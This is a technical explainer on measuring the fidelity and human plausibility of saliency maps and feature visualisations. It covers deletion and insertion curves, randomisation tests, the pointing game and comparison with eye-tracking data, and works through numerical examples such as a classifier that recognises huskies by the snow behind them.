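# Measuring the fidelity and human plausibility of saliency maps and feature visualisations together

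## Saliency maps, feature visualisations and the two things to be measured

Saliency maps and feature visualisations are pictures that show people what an image model responds to. The model is usually a neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces a probability for every label. Researchers use pictures because the network has millions of weights, and nobody can work out its behaviour by looking at them directly. A saliency map marks the parts of one photograph that mattered for one output. A feature visualisation shows the kind of image that activates one component of the network, regardless of which photograph the network is processing.

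A saliency map or feature visualisation can misrepresent the model, and people can also draw false conclusions from an accurate one. Testing for one of these failures reveals little about the other.

### A map of one photograph

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each region of one input image by its importance to the model's output. Software usually overlays the scores on the image as a heat map. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses huskies as its running example. A map explaining why a classifier labelled a photograph "husky" should, in that example, highlight what distinguishes huskies from other dogs, such as the fur pattern or the blue eyes.

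The scores can be computed in many ways. Perturbation methods change parts of the image and measure how much the output changes. Integrated Gradients, a widely used alternative, gradually blends the photograph in from a blank starting image and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. Elisha and colleagues see no consensus on what saliency maps are for. A patch of fur may help explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat", so a viewer with the wrong question in mind can misread an accurate map.

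### An image made for one unit

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) write that saliency methods concern the response to an individual image, while feature visualisations concern the general sensitivity of a unit. A unit is the part of the network to be explained. It may be a single neuron, a channel (one learned filter that the network applies at every position of the image) or a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons).

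Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that researchers hope each feature stands for one concept, which would make it a better candidate for explanation than a neuron.

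In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) optimised an image to activate channel 143 in the layer "mixed4a" of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might conclude that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between the images. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but the fur texture remained.

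Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed the revised reading. One that activated the channel showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Real dataset images that strongly activate a unit are its natural exemplars, and they serve either as an explanation themselves or as a baseline for judging optimised images. The first optimised image of channel 143 was recognisable and activated the channel, but it suggested too narrow a concept.

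### Activation maximisation

The standard way to make such an image is activation maximisation, which the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) traces to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Training adjusts the weights of a network to suit a set of images. Activation maximisation holds the weights still and adjusts the image. Write a(w, x) for the activation of the chosen unit when a network with weights w processes image x. The goal is

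x* = arg max a(w, x), taken over all images x.

The search proceeds by gradient ascent. It starts from random noise, x₀, and repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε·∂a/∂x_t

The gradient ∂a/∂x_t has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the activation rises as that value rises. It comes from backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training. The small number ε sets the step size. Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *IntActEval*, ran 250 updates per image; Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 with a more elaborate optimiser. Neither number of updates guarantees the best possible image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) classifies the problem as non-convex in general, so the ascent can stop at a local peak, and a different starting point can lead to a different image.

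An invented unit that reads only two neighbouring pixels illustrates the method. Its activation is a = 2x₁ − 2x₂, with pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The ascent starts from flat grey, (0.5, 0.5), where a = 0. The gradient is (2, −2), so with ε = 0.1 the first update gives (0.7, 0.3) and a = 0.8. The second gives (0.9, 0.1) and a = 1.6. The third takes the pixels to their limits, (1, 0), where a = 2. The two grey neighbours have become white and black because nothing in the objective favours smoothness.

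Something similar happens in real networks. Olah and colleagues report that unconstrained optimisation yields an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. They link these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. The cause is only partly clear, but they suspect layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, because these create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back towards the pixels.

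### What regularisers do

A regulariser is a constraint or penalty that keeps the optimised image smooth or natural-looking. Olah and colleagues distinguish three families.

Frequency penalties act on the fine patterns directly, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image during the ascent. In the two-pixel example, subtracting 5(x₁ − x₂)² from the objective moves the end point from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4), provided the steps are small. The image becomes smoother, but the activation falls from 2 to 0.4. The penalty also discourages genuine edges, because they are fine detail too. Bilateral filters, which blur while preserving edges, reduce this problem a little.

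Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image at random before an update. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment loses its effect after a small shift, so the ascent tends to produce patterns that survive these changes. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels at every step, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Gathers and colleagues, whose networks classified images only 32 pixels wide, shifted by up to 4 pixels every ten updates and rotated by up to 5 degrees every twenty.

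Learned priors are stronger. A generative model trained on many photographs restricts the search to images that it can produce or rates as probable. This gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. Gathers and colleagues go further, arguing that the generator adds layers that the original network lacks, so the picture may be faithful to the two combined but not to the original network.

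These choices change the image. Gathers and colleagues applied five variants of the method to one layer of a network, keeping the weights fixed, and obtained drastically different images. Someone who saw only one of the five could not tell how much of it came from the regulariser.

### Four properties to keep apart

Fidelity, which most of the literature calls faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation represents what the model computes. For saliency maps, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires the map to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others, and holds that visual inspection cannot establish this. Feature visualisations are usually judged by activation. Gathers and colleagues count an image as faithful if it maximises the activation of the unit or layer it is meant to explain. This is a narrower requirement than representing everything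 the unit does, as channel 143 shows.

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people recognise or expect. A feature visualisation for "bird" is plausible if people can find a beak, feathers and wings in it. Strongly activating the target does not ensure that an image is plausible. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), researchers used a model of brain responses to optimise images for targets that included a face-selective brain area. Across repeated runs for that area, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like.

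Intelligibility is how far people can form a definite and shared idea of what an explanation shows, whether or not they expected it. The word "interpretability" often, but not always, refers to this property. Rai and colleagues use it for how easily a person can understand the description of a feature. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines it without reference to people. The paper treats an explanation as a distribution q of images, which is faithful if the average activation over q reaches a set level, and interpretable if q stays close to the distribution p of natural images. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. This is a proxy for human understanding. Closeness to natural images may help people understand a picture, but a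 random sample of natural photographs would also do very well on this criterion and teach a viewer nothing about the unit.

Predictive understanding is how well people who have seen an explanation can predict the model's response to new images. It is commonly tested with a forced-choice task, in which participants study the explanation of a unit and then pick which of two new images activates the unit strongly. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. A person may immediately recognise what the picture in an explanation shows and still predict badly, because the unit responds to some other aspect of the picture.

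### Why fidelity needs its own test

The standard argument for separating these properties comes from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A system can have one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce convincing reasons for a model's decisions, but those reasons may have played no part in the decisions.

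Acting on a plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, because an implausible one would at least have made the judge wary.

From this they conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need an explanation. Labels that people supply are also unsuitable, because they reflect beliefs about what the model *should* do.

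Measuring whether users perform better with an explanation does not establish its fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight is arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg are less strict about forward simulation, in which people try to reproduce the model's decisions from the input and the explanation alone, and list it among existing approaches to faithfulness. However, a wrong prediction may come from a flaw in the explanation or a mistake by the person reading it, which is a reason to treat predictive understanding as a separate property.

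*There is More to Attention* (2025) takes the opposite side. It compares saliency maps with records of where people looked in each image, which it treats as ground truth, and argues that plausibility should take precedence because the maps are for human readers. The premise is fair, but the conclusion does not follow for readers who want to learn about the model. Agreement with human gaze is evidence about the model only if the model uses the regions that people look at, and the map is often meant to show whether it does.

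Any explanation simplifies the model and therefore loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree rather than judged as all or nothing. Their argument also allows researchers to measure both the fidelity and the plausibility of the same picture, as long as human opinion doesn't affect the fidelity score.

### The husky in the snow

Imagine a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Cover the snow, and the probability of "husky" falls from 0.90 to 0.15; cover the dog, and it falls only to 0.85. Four maps are possible:

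| The map highlights | Fidelity | Plausibility | Effect on the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snow | High | Low | Looks wrong, and exposes the model's flaw |
| The dog | Low | High | Looks right, and hides the flaw |
| Scattered pixels in a corner | Low | Low | Of no use, though unlikely to win trust |
| The dog, for a different model that does rely on the dog | High | High | Looks right, and is right |

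Fixing the problem in the last row requires a different model. No faithful map of the snow classifier can match what people expect to see, so a low plausibility score may indicate a problem with the classifier rather than with the method that drew the map. The snow map is implausible but easy to understand, and people asked only whether it "looks right" would give a low score to the most useful picture in the table.

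The example reverses a real experiment. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. The classifier learned to label snowy scenes "wolf". Graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then saw the same images again with an explanation of each prediction. After the explanations, the number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The group was small and expert, and the same people answered twice. No one was shown a false map highlighting the animal, so the experiment doesn't tell us how many would have believed one.

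### The case for measuring both

Separate averages cannot show whether the same picture passes both tests. If 60 of 100 maps pass a fidelity test and 60 pass a test with people, anywhere from 20 to 60 could pass both. If the two tests used different images or models, even that range no longer holds. Choosing a method on one score alone is also risky, because Zhou and colleagues, among others, think fidelity and plausibility often conflict.

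Gathers and colleagues scored five feature-visualisation methods on seven networks for fidelity alone, using the activation that the images produced, and judged plausibility by eye. As an essential next step, they called for a quantitative plausibility metric and an evaluation that "jointly measures a visualization's fidelity to the model and its human interpretability". In the same passage, they asked for explanations that are "both faithful and intelligible", as though plausibility, intelligibility and interpretability were the same thing. The snow map would score low on plausibility and high on intelligibility, so anyone who takes up the proposal has to decide which of them to measure. They must also decide whether to report that result alongside fidelity or combine the two into a composite score, a single number computed from two or more separate measurements.

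## Measuring how faithful a saliency map is to the model

Researchers test a saliency map by making a change whose effect a faithful map should predict, because nobody has the correct map for a real network to compare it with. Most tests cover parts of the image and record how the model's output changes. Other tests retrain the model, randomise its weights or plant a known cause in the image. All of these tests rest on assumptions, and when an assumption fails, a poor map can get a good score.

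### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion starts with the original photograph and removes regions in order of their importance in the saliency map, highest first. Removing a region means covering it with a fill, such as black or the average colour of the dataset. After each removal, the model classifies the altered image, and the tester records the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. If the map ranks the regions that the model uses highest, this probability falls early. The deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed, and a smaller area is better.

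Suppose that two maps of the same photograph give these readings:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.319 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.544 |

Each quarter of the curve contributes the average of its two end readings, multiplied by 0.25. For map A, that gives 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075) = 0.319. Both curves start and end at the same values because the image starts intact and ends covered, whichever map sets the order. Map A scores better because the useful regions are covered sooner in its order.

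Areas from different papers are rarely comparable because conventions differ. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, divide every reading by the largest one, which would change the two areas to 0.354 and 0.604. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, stop after removing at most 15 per cent of the pixels and record the model's raw class score rather than its probability.

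Insertion does the reverse, usually starting from a blurred copy of the photograph and restoring the most important regions first, so a larger area is better. Deletion tests whether the model needs the highlighted regions, while insertion tests whether they are enough. The two can disagree when, for example, a model can recognise a husky from either its fur or its eyes. Covering the fur may then change the prediction little, although restoring the fur alone brings it back.

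In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show that the two areas add up to one when both tests use the same fill. But their formula for the deletion curve removes the *least* important pixels first, so the result does not make ordinary deletion redundant.

Anyone who uses either curve also assumes that one ranking can be right at every stage. A dog classifier might start at a probability of 0.90. Covering the nose lowers it to 0.60. Covering one eye lowers it to 0.80, because the other eye is still visible, but covering both eyes lowers it to 0.20. Covering the nose and one eye lowers it to 0.50. The nose is therefore the best single region to remove and the eyes are the best pair, so no ranking is best for both one region and two. If covering all three leaves 0.10, the ranking that starts with the eyes has the smaller area under the deletion curve (0.500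 against 0.533), although the nose matters most on its own.

Møller and colleagues call the missing property monotonicity, which requires that the best set of n regions always lie inside the best set of n + 1. They prove that when it holds, the ranking with the best area also identifies the best set of every size.

### Damage or lost evidence

The main flaw in these tests is that they use altered images on networks trained with intact photographs. A photograph of a husky with a quarter of its pixels blacked out is outside the training distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images used in training. The probability may fall because the image is damaged, even if the covered pixels held no evidence.

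*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much this can matter. It tested several saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier, using a "black" fill far darker than any value in the test scans. The methods' deletion areas ranged from 0.346 to 0.358, and removing patches in random order gave 0.355, so on that evidence the maps were about as informative as a random ordering.

The result changed when the researchers used attention masking, which works in transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. Masking excludes a patch from the network's computations, so the patch needs no fill. The random order then scored 0.512, and the methods did better, at 0.336 to 0.417. (A second table in the paper gives up to 0.447 for the same setting, which is still better than random.) The methods also beat the random order when the researchers filled each patch with the lowest intensity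 in its own scan, at 0.323 to 0.388 against 0.476. A suitable fill may therefore be enough for networks that don't allow attention masking. Attention masking isn't a complete solution, because a transformer trained on whole images may respond oddly to missing patches.

Every fill has drawbacks. Gevaert and colleagues note that the average colour barely changes a pixel that was already close to it, and that a flat patch can introduce sharp artificial edges. Random colours destroy more information but add even more fine detail. Blurring adds less fine detail but may leave part of the evidence in place. Stopping after 15 per cent of the pixels limits the damage to the image but ignores most of the map. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, average-colour and blurred fills. This makes the score less dependent on one choice, but readers cannot tell from the average whether the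 ranking of the methods changed between fills.

In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a more drastic fix called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes a map for every training image, covers each map's highest-ranked pixels, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered images. Because the new model is trained on images containing the fill, the fill should no longer be outside its training distribution. If the maps found the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several saliency methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

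Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that ROAR needs extensive computing and can score only a method as a whole, not an individual map. Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR no longer tests the original model, because the retrained one can use different evidence. For the classifier that recognises huskies by snow, ROAR would cover the snow and train a new model, which could learn to recognise the dogs instead. Accuracy might hardly fall, so the snow map would get a poor score even though it was faithful to the original model. The fill may also not be neutral, because the shape and position of the covered area can reveal the class.

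ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each removed pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours plus a little noise, then tests the original model without retraining it. This takes far less compute than ROAR and tests the model that the map is supposed to explain. ROAD still assumes that the replacements resemble ordinary input to the network but carry no evidence from the original pixels. That becomes harder to satisfy as the removed area grows, because fewer original neighbours remain.

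### Testing the sizes of the scores

Deletion uses only the order of the regions. A map that scores two regions 0.90 and 0.10 gets the same area as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests whether the scores predict how far the output will move:

infidelity = average of (β·(I·e) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here f(x) is the model's output for image x, e is the map, and I is the change subtracted from the image. I·e multiplies the change at each pixel by that pixel's score and adds up the results. The factor β rescales the map to fit the observed changes in output as closely as possible. A lower result means the map is more faithful to the model.

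Suppose that covering region 1 lowers the output by 0.40, covering region 2 lowers it by 0.10, and covering both lowers it by 0.60. A map scores the regions 0.3 and 0.1. If covering a region subtracts one unit of brightness, the map's totals for the three coverings are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, which become 0.43, 0.14 and 0.57 after rescaling. The average squared error between these totals and the actual drops in output is about 0.001. If the map swapped the two scores, the error would be about 0.053.

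To measure Sensitivity-n, the tester removes many random sets of n pixels and correlates each set's total saliency score with the resulting fall in the model's output. Gevaert and colleagues used 100 sets, which is a small sample for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. When they removed whole segments instead of scattered pixels, the results varied much less between repeated runs, especially for large images.

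An older measure is the correlation between each pixel's saliency score and the change in the model's output when only that pixel is changed. Tomsett and colleagues found average correlations close to zero for every saliency method they tried. A plausible reason is that removing one pixel takes away very little information while its neighbours remain.

Infidelity and Sensitivity-n evaluate the whole map, including its low scores, but they assume that the effects of regions roughly add up. The dog classifier violates that assumption because each eye has an effect of 0.10 alone, while the two together have an effect of 0.70.

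Some scores that need less computation use the map as a mask. Average drop, for example, dims the parts that the map marks as unimportant and measures how much the model's confidence falls. A map that marks nearly everything as important scores well because almost nothing is dimmed, and a dummy method called Fake-CAM gets a good score this way.

### Randomising the model's weights

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that leaves the image unchanged. The tester computes a map, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and computes the map again. A method that explains what the network learned should produce a very different map. If the two maps remain similar, the method is probably responding to the image, much as an edge detector would.

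Gevaert and colleagues compared the rankings of pixels in the two maps and failed any method whose rank correlation exceeded 0.2 in absolute value. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way, failed on all eight datasets, while Integrated Gradients passed on all of them. Score-CAM and XRAI had high correlations on many datasets, although their developers had reported that they passed. Score-CAM's developers had judged the maps only by eye, and XRAI's had tested only on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. XRAI also passed on MNIST in the new study but failed on other datasets.

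Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, because a method that produced fresh random noise each time would pass easily. Hedström and colleagues (2023) showed that the usual similarity measures favour noisy methods. The result also depends on how the tester randomises the weights. Binder and colleagues (2023) found that channels with strong activations are likely to keep contributing strongly when only some layers are random. A faithful map could therefore stay partly the same, so Gevaert and colleagues randomised the whole network.

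### Tasks with a known cause

Researchers can also build a task in which they know what the model should use. Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects from one image collection onto scenes from another, and trained models to recognise either the object or the scene. A map for the object model should give the pasted area more importance than a map for the scene model does. This tests the map against something close to a right answer, but researchers still have to assume that each model learned the intended cue. A model might instead react to the unnatural outline of the pasted object.

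Impact coverage measures how well a saliency map highlights a known cause of the model's prediction. The tester adds an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the prediction, to an existing photograph. If the patch covers 100 pixels, the tester takes the map's top 100 pixels and divides their overlap with the patch by the total area the two cover together. An overlap of 60 pixels gives 60/140, or 0.43.

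The patch caused the change, but perhaps only part of the patch was necessary, in which case a precise map that marked only that part would score badly. Gevaert and colleagues add that patches usually have strong contrast, so a method that simply marks high-contrast areas could score well.

Results from artificial tasks may not transfer. Tomsett and colleagues tried generating images from explicit rules so that they would know the correct maps. This worked only with very simple models, and the results did not indicate what happened with more complex ones.

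### How far the metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues (2019) used only one small network, but they raised the doubts that later work has tried to resolve. They computed maps for 10,000 images, each 32 pixels wide, with four saliency methods and an edge detector that had no access to the network. They then removed pixels, both from most to least important and in the reverse order, and measured the average fall in the model's output.

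The study measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing, treating each image as a judge that ranks the saliency methods. Alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between judges and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had been easy to rank consistently.

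Averages can still be useful when alpha is low, and with 10,000 images they were very precise. But knowing which method scored best on average gave little guidance about which map to trust for a particular photograph.

The results also reversed when the order of removal changed. When the most important pixels were removed first, the best methods were SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, and gradient⊙input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best and gradient⊙input came last. Edge detectors give low scores to flat areas of colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs, so the edge detector scored well without using any information about the model.

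Gevaert and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on a larger scale, with more than a dozen methods and 256 images from each of eight datasets. Most pairs of metrics were still weakly correlated, which suggests that they measure different properties. The choice of fill mattered less than the 2019 study might suggest. For ordinary deletion, scores from different fills correlated with each other at 0.75 to 0.87, but for insertion, the correlation between an average-colour fill and a random one was only 0.54. They also found the two orders of removal largely redundant, contrary to the earlier reversal.

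The ranking of methods changed between datasets. DeepSHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that takes more computation, beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of the ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but DeepLIFT won on most MNIST images. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence of how methods will rank on a different dataset or model, and anyone choosing a method has to repeat the test on their own data and model.

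### The claim of one optimum for ten metrics

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that the metrics share a goal despite their disagreement. It rewrites ten metrics in one notation and claims that a single map is optimal for all of them. Four of the metrics compare the sizes of scores with changes in output, as infidelity does, and six use only their ranking, as deletion does.

The proof starts from an ideal map, in which removing a set of regions with a higher total score always has at least as large an effect as removing a set with a lower total. Removing regions in order of their scores on such a map takes out the set with the highest total at every step, and so produces the largest possible fall each time. This order is therefore optimal for the deletion metric, and similar reasoning covers the other ranking metrics.

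The proof's weakness is that it assumes such a map exists, and none does for the dog classifier. Removing the nose has a larger effect than removing the left eye, so the nose needs a higher score. The nose and right eye must then have a higher total than the two eyes. But removing both eyes has a larger effect than removing the nose and right eye, so no set of scores can satisfy both conditions. Real networks often combine evidence in this way, so the theorem does not give a correct answer for them.

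Guo and colleagues also trained a network to approximate the ideal map. They trained it on maps from existing methods, leaving out any map that scored badly on at least one of the ten metrics. The resulting explainer had the best average rank on all 12 tasks, which covered images, text and tabular data, but it was not the best on every metric. For a ResNet classifier on ImageNet, five older methods did better than its deletion area of 0.106, including Integrated Gradients at 0.078. The appendix also gives identical numbers for two different image tasks, so at least one of those tables must be wrong. The results support the claim that the method is good overall, but not that its maps are optimal on every metric at once.

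Møller and colleagues also train directly on a fidelity score, but state their assumption more openly. Their method, Ra-NEM, repeatedly keeps a random number of the highest-ranked pixels, compares the model's output for those pixels with its output for the whole image, and adjusts the map to bring the two closer. Because this increases the insertion area by design, a high insertion area shows that the training worked, and evidence of fidelity has to come from a test not used in training. They report that the maps also pass the randomisation test and do well on several other metrics.

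### Choosing a metric and recognising an artefact

The choice depends on what the reader of the map wants to know:

| Purpose | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Find the regions that a prediction depends on | Deletion, with a fill that suits the images |
| Find regions that are enough for the prediction | Insertion |
| Find how few pixels must go before the label changes | Minimal subset deletion, which counts them |
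| Check the scores across the whole map | Infidelity, or Sensitivity-n on segments |
| Check that a method depends on what the network learned | Randomisation of all the weights |
| Find which pixels carry information about the label in a dataset | ROAR |
| Check that a method can find a cause known in advance | Pasted objects or adversarial patches |

Gevaert and colleagues recommend first discarding methods that fail the randomisation test. They then compare the remaining methods with a baseline, and finally with each other, image by image. For a fair comparison, the maps must also either all explain a chosen class or all ignore class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports a deletion area of 0.336 for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the regions that favour a chosen class. When the researchers averaged its maps over all classes to match methods that ignore class, the area rose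 to 0.475, not far below the 0.512 of a random order.

The clearest sign of an artefact is a score that a random order nearly matches. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on plant diseases, reports insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925 for its two saliency methods, but random orders scored 0.902 on the plant images. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a lower area of 0.888 for Grad-CAM, but random orders scored only 0.605 on the hand signs. The best plant map therefore captured about 31 per cent of the possible improvement over a random order, and the sign-language map about 72 per cent.

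An edge detector is a stricter control, because it produces tidy maps without using the network. If it beats the saliency methods, the scores probably reflect the structure of the image. It is also a warning if the best-scoring method changes when only the colour used to replace deleted pixels changes. In the study by Tomsett and colleagues, gradient⊙input scored best on ordinary deletion when the pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP scored best when they were replaced with random colours.

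Averages can also hide images whose classification fails under any kind of damage. Tomsett and colleagues found that, for SHAP, the fall in the model's output when the most important pixels were removed first had a correlation of 0.77 across photographs with the fall when the least important were removed first. Where both falls are large, a steep deletion curve may show only that the classification is fragile. Comparing the curve with one from random deletion of the same photograph helps to separate that fragility from the quality of the map.

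## Measuring how a saliency map fares with people

A saliency map can do well on every fidelity test even if people learn nothing from it. Researchers assess how a map fares with people by measuring how much it overlaps with what people mark or look at, asking people to rate it, or testing whether people who have studied it can predict the model's behaviour.

Papers often use one name for these different measurements, or different names for the same one. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares saliency maps with eye-tracking records and presents this as evidence about the explanations' fidelity. *There is More to Attention* makes the same kind of comparison and claims that it directly assesses human interpretability. But the eye-tracking participants looked at photographs, not saliency maps, so the comparison cannot show whether anyone understood the maps.

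### Overlap with a marked object

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the simplest overlap test, the pointing game. It needs photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The tester picks a class in the photograph, computes the map for that class and finds the highest-scoring pixel. If the pixel lies on an object of that class, the map scores a hit; otherwise, a miss. Accuracy for a class is hits / (hits + misses), and the final score is the average over classes. A method with 80 hits in 100 dog photographs and 30 hits in 50 ball photographs scores 70 per cent, the average of 80 and 60. Zhang and colleagues also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the outline, to be fair to methods that produce coarse maps.

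Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, which makes the pointing game easier. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5 per cent on PASCAL VOC07, a standard collection, and 27.7 per cent on COCO, where many scenes contain several kinds of object. One established saliency method scored 68.1 per cent on VOC07 with one of the networks, slightly worse than pointing at the centre. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results for harder photographs, in which the target filled less than a quarter of the image and at least one other labelled class was present. On these, pointing at the centre scored only 42.6 per cent for VOC07 and 19.4 per cent for COCO.

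The original pointing game uses only the map's highest-scoring pixel. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes an energy-based version, which divides the total score inside the object's box by the total score of the whole map. A map that peaks inside the box but has 70 per cent of its total score outside it counts as a hit in the original game and scores 0.30 in the energy-based version.

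Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the map covers the object. The tester keeps the map's pixels above some threshold, then divides the area they share with an object mask by the total area the two cover together. Impact coverage uses the same formula, with the adversarial patch in place of the object mask. Many tests replace both shapes with rectangular boxes and count any IoU below 0.5 as a failure.

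A map that marks only a dog's face can do well in the pointing game and fail on IoU. Zhang and colleagues found that the pointing game and box overlap ranked two versions of their own method in opposite orders. The contrastive version, which subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", scored 85.1 per cent in the pointing game on VOC07, against 79.3 for the plain version. When they tested box overlap on ImageNet, the contrastive version failed on 57.0 per cent of photographs and the plain one on 38.7. Readers also need to check which formula a paper used, because *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (2020) reports IoU scores as pointing game scores.

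### When the model does not look where people do

All of these scores rise when the map highlights the objects that people outlined, whether or not the model relies on those objects. For the classifier that recognises huskies by snow, a faithful map peaks on the snow and counts as a miss, while an unfaithful map that peaks on the dog counts as a hit.

Zhang and colleagues show a real case that may be similar. Taps often appear with sinks, and their map focused on the tap instead of the sink. They present this as a typical failure, but if the network recognises sinks partly by their taps, the map is accurate and reveals something useful. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues more generally that misses may be the most informative cases, and adds that a saliency method's score can be only as good as the classifier it explains.

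One remedy is to add a second test that depends only on the classifier, as *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) does. The paper suggests that the two tests together can reveal a classifier that works well but uses counterintuitive cues. Such a classifier's maps would do well on the second test and badly in the pointing game.

Another approach replaces the outlined object with a whole photograph. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arrange four photographs in a square, two from the target class and two from other classes. They calculate the share of the map's positive scores that falls on the two target photographs. If those photographs hold 60 units of positive score and the others hold 20, the result is 60/80, or 0.75. When the target class is husky, positive scores on the surrounding snow count in the map's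 favour, although an outline of the dog would exclude them. The method still assumes that evidence for a class appears mainly in photographs of that class, which would be false if the square also included a snowy photograph of a wolf.

### Similarity to human attention

Researchers can also compare a saliency map with a record of where people looked. An eye tracker records fixations, the points where the gaze rests. Blurring these points and combining them across viewers gives a human attention map. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) lists five standard measures of similarity:

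| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Whether the two maps rise and fall together |
| Similarity (SIM) | The overlap, after scaling each map to add up to 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | How far one map, as a distribution, departs from the other |
| Normalised scanpath saliency | The model map's average score at fixated points, in standard deviations from its mean |
| AUC-Judd | How well the model map's scores separate fixated pixels from the rest |

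The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Suppose that people looking at a husky give 0.5 of their attention to its head, 0.3 to its body and 0.1 to each of two patches of snow. The snow classifier's map gives the same regions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. SIM adds up the smaller of the two values for each region, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, which looks like moderate agreement. The Pearson correlation is −0.94, because the map gives most weight to the regions that people looked at least.

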